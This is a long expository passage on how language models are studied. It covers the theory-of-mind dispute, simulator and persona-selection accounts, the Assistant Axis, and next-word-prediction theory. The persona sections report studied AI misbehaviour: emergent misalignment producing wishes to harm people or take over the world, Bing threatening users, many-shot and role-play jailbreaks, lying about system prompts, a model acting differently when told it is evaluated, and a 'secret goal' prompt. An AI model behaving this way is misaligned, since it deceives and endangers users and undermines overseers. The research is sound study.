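Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, include secrecy and reproducibility among the new problems that language models raise for philosophers. Nobody outside the company knows what text a commercial model learned from, so outsiders can't rule out that it is recalling the answers to a test. On programming-contest problems that were not in its training data, for example, GPT-4 did much worse than its reported score. An experimenter who gives such a model a well-known psychological test has to assume that it isn't recalling the answers, much as Meehl's psychologist had to make an assumption about his shyness questionnaire. In this case, though, someone at the company might know whether the assumption holds.

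The models also change after release. Companies say little about when they update a model or what they change, and Vaugrante and colleagues point out that this makes a study hard to repeat even on what is nominally the same model. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a further problem they call "training away". When researchers publish questions that a model gets wrong, or just submit them through the company's service, the company may use those questions in further training. Hu and colleagues compare this to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table, and adds the right answer to the table whenever it makes a mistake. The program will make fewer and fewer mistakes without ever learning to multiply. New questions help only for a while, because the company can train on those too.

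Companies also withdraw models altogether. In January 2024 OpenAI withdrew davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 at the centre of the dispute described below, so nobody outside the company can rerun the experiments done on it.

Open-weight models avoid much of this, because anyone can download their parameters and keep a copy that never changes. The one effect that reappeared in 2024 did so on Llama 3, an open-weight model, so people can still check it. Hu and colleagues recommend open models for this reason, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) draws its evidence from 41 of them. An open-weight model may still have seen the test questions in training, which is hard to check unless its developer also publishes the training text. And much of the literature is about closed models. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covered 58 papers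 on theory of mind in machines and found that OpenAI's GPT models dominated the work on language models.

### The theory-of-mind dispute

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people, including beliefs one knows to be false. Psychologists test children for it with false-belief stories. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A child who understands that people can be mistaken will expect Sam to think the bag contains chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, and Mark moves it to a box. The child should expect John to look in the basket when he returns.

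Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 such stories to successive versions of GPT-3. The May 2020 version got about 40% right, like a typical child aged three and a half, and the January 2022 version got 70%, like a six-year-old. Davinci-003, from November 2022, got about 90%. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories for the study, so the model could not have memorised them. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning to predict language, since people's writing is full of characters who believe different things.

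Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied the same month. Using Kosinski's published materials, he made eight small alterations that should have changed the answer. He made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and the model still gave a 95% probability that she believed it held chocolate. When Sam couldn't read, the probability was 98%, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself, it was 87%. In the story of the cat, Ullman asked where Mark, who had moved the cat, thought it was, and the model gave a 99% probability that he thought it was in the basket.

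Ullman argued that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine gets a hundred easy products such as 3 × 7 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be misleading to call it more than 99% successful at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. Ullman first reported that, for the transparent bag, the model also predicted that Sam would love eating chocolate, but he corrected this after finding that it depended on an accidental double space in his prompt. With a single space, the model favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%.

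Kosinski had posted seven versions of his paper by November 2024, the later ones titled *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. He objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 stories, and that failing on a transparent bag might show only that a model doesn't understand transparency. But he also corrected his stories and added controls like Ullman's, such as versions in which the character looks inside the bag or hears from a cousin what it contains. A model now had to answer 16 prompts correctly to get credit for one story. Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% when he corrected the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4, released in the meantime, scored 75%, about the same as six-year-olds.

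The 20% supports Ullman less than it appears to, because the scoring exaggerates the fall. The controls raised the number of prompts per story from four to sixteen, and a model had to answer all of them correctly to pass the story. A model that answers each prompt correctly 88% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, would pass $0.88^4$, or 60%, of the stories with four prompts and $0.88^{16}$, or 13%, with sixteen. Davinci-003 could therefore have dropped from 60% to around 20% even if the controls were no harder for it than the original stories. GPT-4's score is more informative, because a model that always answered as if the character were wrong would have failed every control and scored zero.

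*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still credits Kosinski with finding that GPT-3.5 scored 93%, the level of a nine-year-old, even though that first figure was later corrected.

### Larger studies and what each side now concludes

Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested GPT and Llama 2 models on a wider set of tasks and compared them with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Other groups had also found that it did well on tests of this kind, and one recorded a perfect score on stories that neuroscientists use to locate theory of mind in the brain. Failures on altered stories recur as well. Shapira and colleagues found them across a wide set of tasks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the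 leading models match people on many tests but that their performance breaks down when the tests are changed in simple ways. Several groups have therefore reproduced both the high scores and the failures on altered stories, so the sceptics' charge of unreliability is largely wrong here, though people still dispute what these effects show.

Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, now call the evidence mixed and think that the two sides have been answering different questions. Evidence for theory of mind in models mostly shows that they give the same answers as people, while evidence against it mostly suggests that they reach those answers differently. To show why answers alone may mislead, the researchers imagine a robot taking the mirror test, which checks whether an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead reaches for the dot on seeing its reflection. A robot programmed to touch its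 forehead whenever it detects something red would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

Ullman had assumed that people would find his alterations trivial. Strachan and colleagues weakened his argument when they tested people on such stories and found that they did worse too, though not as badly as the models.

Kosinski has, if anything, become bolder, arguing in an interview with PsyPost (2025) that people's words reflect their reasoning, personality and emotions, so a model that predicts the words must model those processes as well. His paper is more cautious and leaves readers to decide whether current models have theory of mind. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, replied that passing isolated tests isn't enough to show it. They want researchers to rule out simpler explanations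 one by one, as those who study animal minds do, until several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion.

### Whether anyone tested a theory

Kosinski did have a theory of sorts, that theory of mind emerges as models get better at language. It predicts that newer and larger models will do better at false-belief stories, and they did. This was not a very risky prediction, since newer and larger models were doing better at most things, and a model that had merely memorised more stories would also have improved. Kosinski also reported a correlation of 0.98 between scores on the two kinds of story across his eleven models, and took this to suggest that a single ability lay behind both. But the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and scores on almost any two language tasks would rise together across models that differ so much.

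Some of the narrower hypotheses faced better tests. Ullman suspected that davinci-003 had picked up a pattern from the many false-belief stories in its training text, in which people look for things in the wrong place. If so, the model should give the same wrong answer for Mark as for John, a mistake nobody who followed the story would make. This risky prediction held when he asked what Mark thought, but only barely when he asked where Mark would look, with 54% for the basket (the wrong answer) and 43% for the box.

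In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-bag story a little at a time to test several explanations of why models fail on it. Their results suggest, as Kosinski had guessed, that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This explanation doesn't cover the story in which Sam writes the label herself, where nothing is transparent. Pang and colleagues took the same kind of failure as a sign that a company had trained its model on false-belief tests. Researchers have now used one result on transparent bags as evidence for at least three explanations, and only experiments like Pi's, which vary the parts of the story separately, can distinguish between them.

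Strachan and colleagues investigated why GPT models had done badly at detecting a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it, while Llama 2 had done better than people. By varying how likely it was that the speaker didn't know, they found that the GPT models could make the inference but were reluctant to commit to it. Llama 2 may simply have tended to say that people didn't know. The original scores alone would have ranked the two families of models in the wrong order.

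Researchers have also looked inside models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave false-belief stories to two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They could use the models' activations to decode separately what the character believed and what was true. Millière and Buckner warn that a model may not use information that researchers can decode from it. But when the researchers in this experiment shifted the activations, the models' performance on the stories changed. This supports the idea that these models keep track of characters' beliefs, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that they only match surface patterns.

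Researchers in this case followed up on their first result, contrary to what the sceptics say. Within three years they had better controls, a comparison with people, and some evidence of what goes on inside the models. The sceptics are right, however, about the lack of general theory. Nearly all the hypotheses the researchers tested were about why one kind of model gets one kind of story wrong, and someone who accepted every one of them would still not know how the next model will do on an untested story. Hu and colleagues expect the answer to whether language models have theory of mind to change with each new model until researchers agree on what the term means.

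Hu and colleagues think a suitable theory already exists in the study of people. On this theory, we assume that others act efficiently to get what they want given what they believe, and we work backwards from their actions to their beliefs and desires. They point to benchmarks built on it. In one, AGENT, a system learns from scenes in which someone takes a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then has to judge scenes in which someone goes through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. The system should manage the new scenes if it has learned that people avoid unnecessary effort, but not if it has learned only about bridges.

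## The case that persona accounts are already a general theory

Hu and colleagues wanted researchers to test language models against a theory of how people understand one another. Defenders of persona accounts think models already contain something like that understanding, because a model has to learn about people to predict what they write. If that is right, and an AI assistant is one of the characters a model can write, a developer can predict the effects of a new kind of training by asking how it would change that character.

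### What a model can learn about writers

A language model learns only from text, and the text on the internet is full of contradictions. Even so, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that a model predicting the next word sometimes forms rough representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. It also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what they say.

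Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, A, and others believe a different set, B. A third group, the O-authors, believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements that its single author believes. He generated 10,000 articles, with equal numbers of the three kinds of author and no author labels, and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-author, 33% with a B-author, and 36% only with an O-author.

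These figures are close to the proportions in the encyclopedia, which would be very unlikely if the network had ignored authorship. Suppose that A and B do not overlap, and that the network picked each statement from either set with equal probability. All ten statements would come from A in about one article in a thousand, and from B equally often. Only about one article in 500 would then have fitted an A-author or a B-author, but nearly two thirds did. The network must have used the early statements in an article to work out what kind of author it was imitating.

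Andreas could also identify an author's type from the network's activations alone, using a simple classifier that was right 98% of the time halfway through an article. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-articles, 89% of its output fitted an A-author. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs about its toy world, but it could produce text that fitted an author with consistent beliefs.

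Author type was almost the only thing to learn in this encyclopedia, so the experiment shows that such learning is possible but not how much of it happens in practice. Andreas also described a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. The activation of one unit predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Larger models still made mistakes that no coherent writer would make. A version of GPT-3 wrote a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but whose mother always made it for them as a child.

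### The simulator and its characters

In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, published a post called "Simulators", which set out the simulator account, on which a language model simulates characters that produce text and is not itself one of those characters. janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a person who wants to stop a fire and a person who wants to start one, but have neither person's aim. In the same way, a model trained only to predict text can produce characters with any goals, and it will continue a story just as readily if a character fails or the scene ends.

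Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed the same idea for chatbots. They treated a chatbot as playing the character that its opening prompt describes. They compared the model to a performer in improvised theatre, because at any moment many characters fit the conversation, and each new word rules some of them out. They thought it slightly misleading to compare the model to an actor, who studies one part in advance.

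Shanahan and colleagues gave the example of a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object and the user guesses. The model just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits every answer it gave. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times, so the game distinguishes the simulator account from the ordinary picture of a single mind with a secret. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledged that a model could avoid this by recording its choice in a note hidden from the user. Many newer models write out private reasoning before they reply, so the test works on them only if the experimenter can rule out such a note.

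Shanahan and colleagues also used the account to interpret alarming behaviour. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others that it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues thought that the conversations had led the model to play familiar parts, such as the rejected lover and the AI that turns on people to protect itself, because its training text contains many examples of both. They did not think that the model's real personality had broken through, and they denied that the simulator has any beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. But they were writing mainly about base models, so they left open how far post-training might change this.

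nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, concentrated on the Assistant. Developers had described this character very thinly, as a helpful and harmless AI, and models had to fill in the rest. They do so partly from whatever people write about language models, including complaints and predictions of disaster. On this view the developers of a chatbot are writing a character whether they mean to or not, and nostalgebraist thought that most of them took too little care over it.

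### What the persona selection model claims

Marks and colleagues gave the idea a name in February 2026 and set it out as a series of claims. They said that none of it was original, and credited Andreas, janus, Shanahan and nostalgebraist among others. Their formal statement has four parts:

- Pre-training teaches a model a probability distribution over personas. This includes competing hypotheses about the Assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
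- Post-training updates the distribution, with each training example serving as evidence. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would have given that reply gain weight, and hypotheses on which it would have replied differently lose weight.
- The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation both affect which version of the Assistant a user meets.
- The Assistant's character is a key determiner of how the whole system behaves. To predict the system, we should ask what the Assistant would do.

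The second claim is that post-training works like conditioning, raising the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the evidence and lowering the weight of the rest. This goes beyond the simulator account, which was mostly about models before post-training.

They do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a system does, and they leave open whether the network could have goals of its own. They accept that post-training can teach new skills, in which case the model also learns that the Assistant has them. They think the Assistant can differ between conversations. For example, a user can sometimes get a harmful answer by first filling the prompt with dozens of invented exchanges in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests. On their account, these exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant agrees to anything.

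Proponents of persona accounts also don't claim that a model always stays in character, since some inputs make a chat model produce raw text like a base model's. They don't claim that it plays the character well, either. A model that can't count the letters in a word will produce an Assistant who can't, however clever the Assistant is supposed to be. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the account harder to refute, because a defender can attribute a strange reply to a clumsy simulation.

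The second claim could easily have been false. Networks that start from random values have learned to play chess and Go better than any person without seeing any human games, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour with no character behind it. Marks and colleagues gave two reasons to expect something different in chatbots. One is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has. They thought the evidence for this was mixed. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to learn codes that are rare in the pre-training corpus, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

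Their other reason is that reuse is easy. When post-training begins, a model can already write characters who pursue goals in many situations, and the post-training examples are nearly all conversations with a helpful and knowledgeable person. Adjusting that ability should take less change than building a second one. They compared this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. The argument is plausible but indirect, and it can't be used to calculate how much reuse to expect.

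### How to read a training example

Marks and colleagues recommend that developers ask what sort of person would have given the reply in a training example, rather than the usual question of whether they want that reply. For example, a user might ask for a short program that saves a file. The Assistant supplies one that works but lets anyone with access to the computer change the file, and the reply does not mention this.

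We first list some characters that the Assistant might be: someone competent and honest, someone careless, someone malicious, and someone sarcastic. Then we ask how likely each would be to write this reply. A competent and honest programmer would hardly ever write it, a careless one might, and a malicious one often would. So training a model on thousands of such examples should make the honest character less likely and the others more likely. Finally, we ask what else the characters that became more likely would do. Malicious people do other harmful things besides sabotaging programs, so the trained model should also behave worse in conversations unrelated to code. How much worse depends on how common each character was to begin with, and the verbal account doesn't include those numbers.

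The method sometimes leads to advice that a developer might not think of. Many companies give their chatbots instructions, called a system prompt, that they want kept private. If a user asks to see the instructions, the chatbot could say that it has none or that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the instructions private, so a developer who checked only for leaks might reward either. But the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

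They think a similar problem could arise if developers train a warm, friendly chatbot to deny having any feelings. Most of us would suspect that a person who talked like that was hiding something, so the model may come to represent the Assistant as someone who hides things.

The prediction about system prompts is the kind of risky prediction that Meehl wanted. An experimenter could test it by training two copies of a model, one on each reply, and comparing how often they lie about other matters. If training only strengthened the replies a model is trained on, the copies should be equally honest about those other matters.

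### Training results that the account connects

The best-known result is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the Assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. They then asked the trained model questions that had nothing to do with programming. On eight questions that they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect also appeared on a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, but at a lower rate of about 6%.

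Marks and colleagues bring this result together with several others:

| Training material | Who would write this? | What the model did elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Someone malicious, subversive or sarcastic | Wished harm on people and wanted to take over the world |
| The same code, with prompts that ask for it | Someone who follows instructions | Showed no broad misalignment |
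| Archaic names for birds | Someone living in the nineteenth century | Stated that the United States has 38 states |
| Replies in the style of the good Terminator from *Terminator 2* | The Terminator | Behaved like the evil Terminator of the first film when told that the year was 1984 |
| Statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German | Not applicable, because the text describes the character directly | Answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin |

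The replies in the second row are essentially the same as in the first, and only the requests differ. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and in 2025 Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues studied it as a way to limit the damage from bad training data. Marks and colleagues compare it to raising children. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. The inoculation result is better evidence for the persona account than emergent misalignment alone. If insecure code did damage simply because it is harmful output, the damage should have spread in both cases.

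The account is probably not only about harmful data, since nobody would call the bird names harmful. They do suggest a particular period, and the United States did have 38 states from 1876 to 1889. In the Terminator experiment, the training replies were all good, but the model still behaved badly when the prompt gave the date of the first film. The rule that bad examples make bad models gives no reason to expect this. A model that had learned to be a particular character, and had also learned from films and reviews what that character does in 1984, could well behave this way.

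The Pangolin experiment tests a different implication. If a model has learned about the Assistant as it learns about anyone else, then reading about the Assistant should affect the model's behaviour, as practising the Assistant's replies does. The training data contained no German replies from Pangolin, so training could not have strengthened them directly. Hua and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it adds type hints to its Python code (notes about what kind of data each part handles) only when someone is evaluating it. The trained model then added type hints when a prompt stated that it was under evaluation, or when it could infer this.

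The same reasoning applies to pre-training. Tice and colleagues (2026) added more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to one pre-training corpus, and more descriptions of AI systems behaving well to another. The assistant trained on the first corpus behaved worse and the one trained on the second behaved better, even after post-training. This supports nostalgebraist's suggestion that models fill in the Assistant's character from what people write about AI. It also gives developers a way to improve the assistant's behaviour, and Marks and colleagues want them to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training text.

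The persona account explains results from several kinds of training with the same question about character. Newell complained that psychologists explained each effect with its own either-or question, whereas here a single explanation covers most of the results. But emergent misalignment surprised the people who found it, and the account explains it after the fact, which is easier than predicting it.

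### Human habits that nobody trained

Chatbots sometimes describe themselves as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

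It is hard to see why a developer would reward any of this, and Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly encourages it to express emotions. They think the model represents the Assistant as rather like a person, so it produces what a person in that position would say. Such language is fairly weak evidence for their view by itself, because almost any account on which models learn from human writing would lead us to expect human turns of phrase.

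Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk, and it is very unlikely that Claude's post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The opening words already implied a secret goal, so only the model's choice of goal is evidence. That choice suggests that the model was drawing on what people have written about AI systems, not on what people in general keep secret.

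### Characters inside the network

If post-training selects a character that the model could already write, as Marks and colleagues propose, researchers should also find that the Assistant shares internal representations with characters in stories. There would be no particular reason to expect this if post-training built the Assistant from nothing.

One tool for checking this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature to work out what it represents. A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the chat model made from it, so post-training seems to leave most of these features in place. Some of them respond both to the Assistant and to fictional characters. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for inner conflict became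 active when the Assistant faced an ethical dilemma and in stories about people facing one.

Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method to investigate emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Among the features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning, one they called the "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. Increasing its activity made the model behave worse, and reducing it made the misaligned behaviour subside. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. This fits the idea that fine-tuning had made an existing kind of character more prominent. A newly built harmful mechanism would be unlikely to use the same feature.

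Chen and colleagues (2025) studied persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these vectors produces the trait. The activations also shift along the same vector when a system prompt asks for the trait, when the prompt contains examples of it, and when fine-tuning instils it. The persona selection model implies something like this, since it treats both prompts and training examples as evidence about who the Assistant is. If fine-tuning worked in a wholly different way, its effects might not have shown up along vectors found with prompts.

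### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of where the Assistant sits among other characters. They told three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to oracle and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five descriptions of each role. For every role that a model played well enough, they averaged the model's activations to get a single point. They then looked for the directions along which the points differed most.

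The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and sea monsters at the other. The correlation between any two models' arrangements of the roles was above 0.92. The researchers then added the Assistant, using answers the models gave when they weren't told to play a role. On a scale from 0 to 1 that covers all the roles, the Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the main direction and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the other leading directions. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activations for the Assistant and the average for all the roles.

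The researchers asked for roles, so it isn't surprising that they found a space of roles. But they had not built in the Assistant's place at its edge, and they could change a model's behaviour by moving it along the axis. When asked to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. When the researchers pushed it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. When they pushed harder, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical and poetic style.

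The axis also matters for safety. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with instructions to play a character who would answer it. Depending on the model, 65% to 89% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the models towards the Assistant end made harmful replies much rarer, and the models often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

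They also devised a gentler method, called activation capping, which acts only when a model has moved too far from the Assistant. If $h$ stands for the activations at some layer, $v$ for the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ for the lowest position allowed, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's current position along the axis. Taking $v$ to have length 1, suppose that the limit is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the method adds $3v$ and brings the position back to 5. In Qwen and Llama this cut harmful replies to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best settings partly by their results on these same prompts and tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

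Models can leave the Assistant end without anyone trying to make them. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but for little of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This agrees with the third claim of the persona selection model, that the context keeps affecting which Assistant a user meets.

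Models were also more likely to give harmful replies the further they had moved from the Assistant end. The researchers had a model play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The distance of its first reply from the Assistant correlated with harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The particular character matters too, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. A theory of characters should predict this difference, but a theory based only on distance from normal behaviour would not.

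The crucial question for the persona selection model is whether the axis existed before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models, applied it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had these models continue openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the base models wrote more often about supportive jobs such as therapist and consultant, and less often about religious callings. So the direction already represented something like a helpful professional before post-training, and the researchers think it became associated with being an AI later.

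Because the axis came from the chat models, this experiment can't show how prominent it was among the base models' own representations. A separate analysis of Gemma partly addresses this. The researchers fed role-playing text to the base model and found main directions nearly identical to the chat model's, but the chat model had written that text. Jack Lindsey is an author of both this study and the persona selection model, so the study is not an independent test of the account. Wang and colleagues, who found the toxic persona feature, worked at OpenAI, a rival company.

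### Whether the search favours personas

Marks and colleagues warn that evidence from inside models may make their account look stronger than it is. They accept that post-training gives a chat model some new representations. But the ones inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret, because they correspond to familiar things in human writing. If so, researchers will mostly find inherited representations, even if the new ones account for much of the model's behavior.

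The worry applies most directly to studies that look for a character from the start. Chen and colleagues chose their traits before they looked for the vectors, and Lu and colleagues began with a list of roles, so neither method was likely to find a mechanism that did not resemble a trait or a role. Wang and colleagues had less of this problem because they searched for whatever had changed during fine-tuning, but they could interpret a feature only by reading the human text that activated it.

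Lu and colleagues found that the directions that distinguish the roles accounted for between 19% and 34% of the variation in the models' activations during ordinary conversations. They think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies, which is reasonable, but much of it could also come from mechanisms that nobody has described. A fairer test would be to measure how much a round of post-training changes a model's behaviour, then hold the known persona directions at their earlier values and see how much of the change remains.

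## The case for theories of training rather than of particular models

The persona studies examined particular models, such as Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and developers soon replace any model with a newer one. Some researchers therefore think that a lasting theory has to be about training. It should explain what a given objective, body of text and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters) tend to produce. Evolutionary theory is similarly about selection rather than any one species. For example, Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later. From this alone, a biologist would expect them to have good spatial memory. In 1989 Balda and Kamil found that the nutcrackers do better on memory tests than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on buried seeds.

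In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to language models. (Autoregression here means predicting the next word from the words before it.) They borrowed the psychologist John Anderson's idea that three things define the problem a mind has to solve: its goal, its environment and the limits on its computing. For a language model, these are next-word prediction, the text of the internet and the design of the network. People now use the models for other purposes, but the original problem should still leave traces, much as people get backaches partly because our spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs. McCoy and colleagues looked for such traces in models. They set post-training aside because next-word prediction takes up far more of the training.

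### Deriving predictions from next-word prediction

The argument starts from Bayes' rule. A model that completes a text well has to find the output that is most probable given the input, and

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output}).$$

The first term on the right, the likelihood, measures how well an output fits the input. The second, the prior, measures how common the output is in general. Some tasks have only one right answer. In the rot-13 cipher, for example, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so a coded message stands for exactly one sentence. The likelihood of every other sentence is zero, so the prior should make no difference. But a network learns the likelihood from examples and never gets it exactly right, so it gives some wrong answers a small likelihood, and the prior then makes a difference.

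Suppose a message in rot-13 stands for "Well, if they don't code, so be it", and "come" is 1,000 times more probable than "code" in such a sentence. If the model decodes rot-13 so unreliably that the message fits "code" only 100 times better than "come", the odds favour "come" by 10 to 1, but if the message fits "code" 10,000 times better, they favour "code" by 10 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it made this calculation, not that it does so.

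The analysis leads to three predictions. Models should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They should do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, because practice makes the likelihood more exact. The probability of the input should matter less than the probability of the answer, because a network can usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones. All three predictions concern which of two cases will be harder for a model, not what it can't do, so a better prompt might raise every score without counting against them.

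### Common and rare answers

To vary the answers, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" To vary the task, they paired a familiar version of a task with an unfamiliar one. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on some of the tests.

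| Task | Easier case, according to the theory | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% (probable sentence) | 13% (improbable sentence) |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% (probable sentence) | 53% (improbable sentence) |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% (probable sentence) | 2% (improbable sentence) |
| Make a word from the first letters of a list | 76% (common word) | 67% (rare word) |
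| Make a word from letters in a list | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse order) |
| Multiply by a fraction and add a number | 33% (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (a formula with no special use) |

The ciphers show the effect of familiarity most clearly. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people often use a shift of 1 to explain this kind of cipher. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Someone who had learned the general method would find all three about equally easy.

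Most of these predictions give only the direction of an effect, and Meehl thought such predictions too easy to confirm. The theory doesn't explain why the penalty for an improbable answer was 81 points in one task and 9 in another. But some of the tests were harder to pass by luck. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending numerical order appeared about equally often. The theory therefore implies that GPT-4 should sort numbers about equally well in both directions, and it did, scoring 82% and 80%.

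The analysis also implies which mistakes a model should make. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in ordinary sentences to a similar but unlikely one, encoded the sentences in rot-13, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. Both models produced the original sentence more often than the correct, altered one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" in a sentence about names. When given text encoded with a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. A model that can barely infer the output from the input should fall back on its prior, and famous quotations are very probable text.

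Some results didn't fit the theory. When decoding text shifted by 2 letters, GPT-4 sometimes put words such as "decryption" and "cipher" into sentences about politics or charity. These words are less probable than the correct ones, so McCoy and colleagues concluded that the model had picked them up from its instructions. GPT-4 was also better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, although 13 is by far the most common in the web text they counted. They suggested that OpenAI's training text might contain a different mix of documents. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and the suggestion protects the theory by blaming an auxiliary hypothesis, the kind of move Meehl described.

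*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) lists two rival explanations of such failures. One is that models lack a world model (an internal picture of how a situation works), and the other is that they do worse the less a task resembles their training. The second explanation would also account for the trouble with unfamiliar ciphers and second letters. It doesn't so easily explain why accuracy on a single cipher fell when only the answer changed, or why the wrong answers were so often more ordinary sentences than the correct ones.

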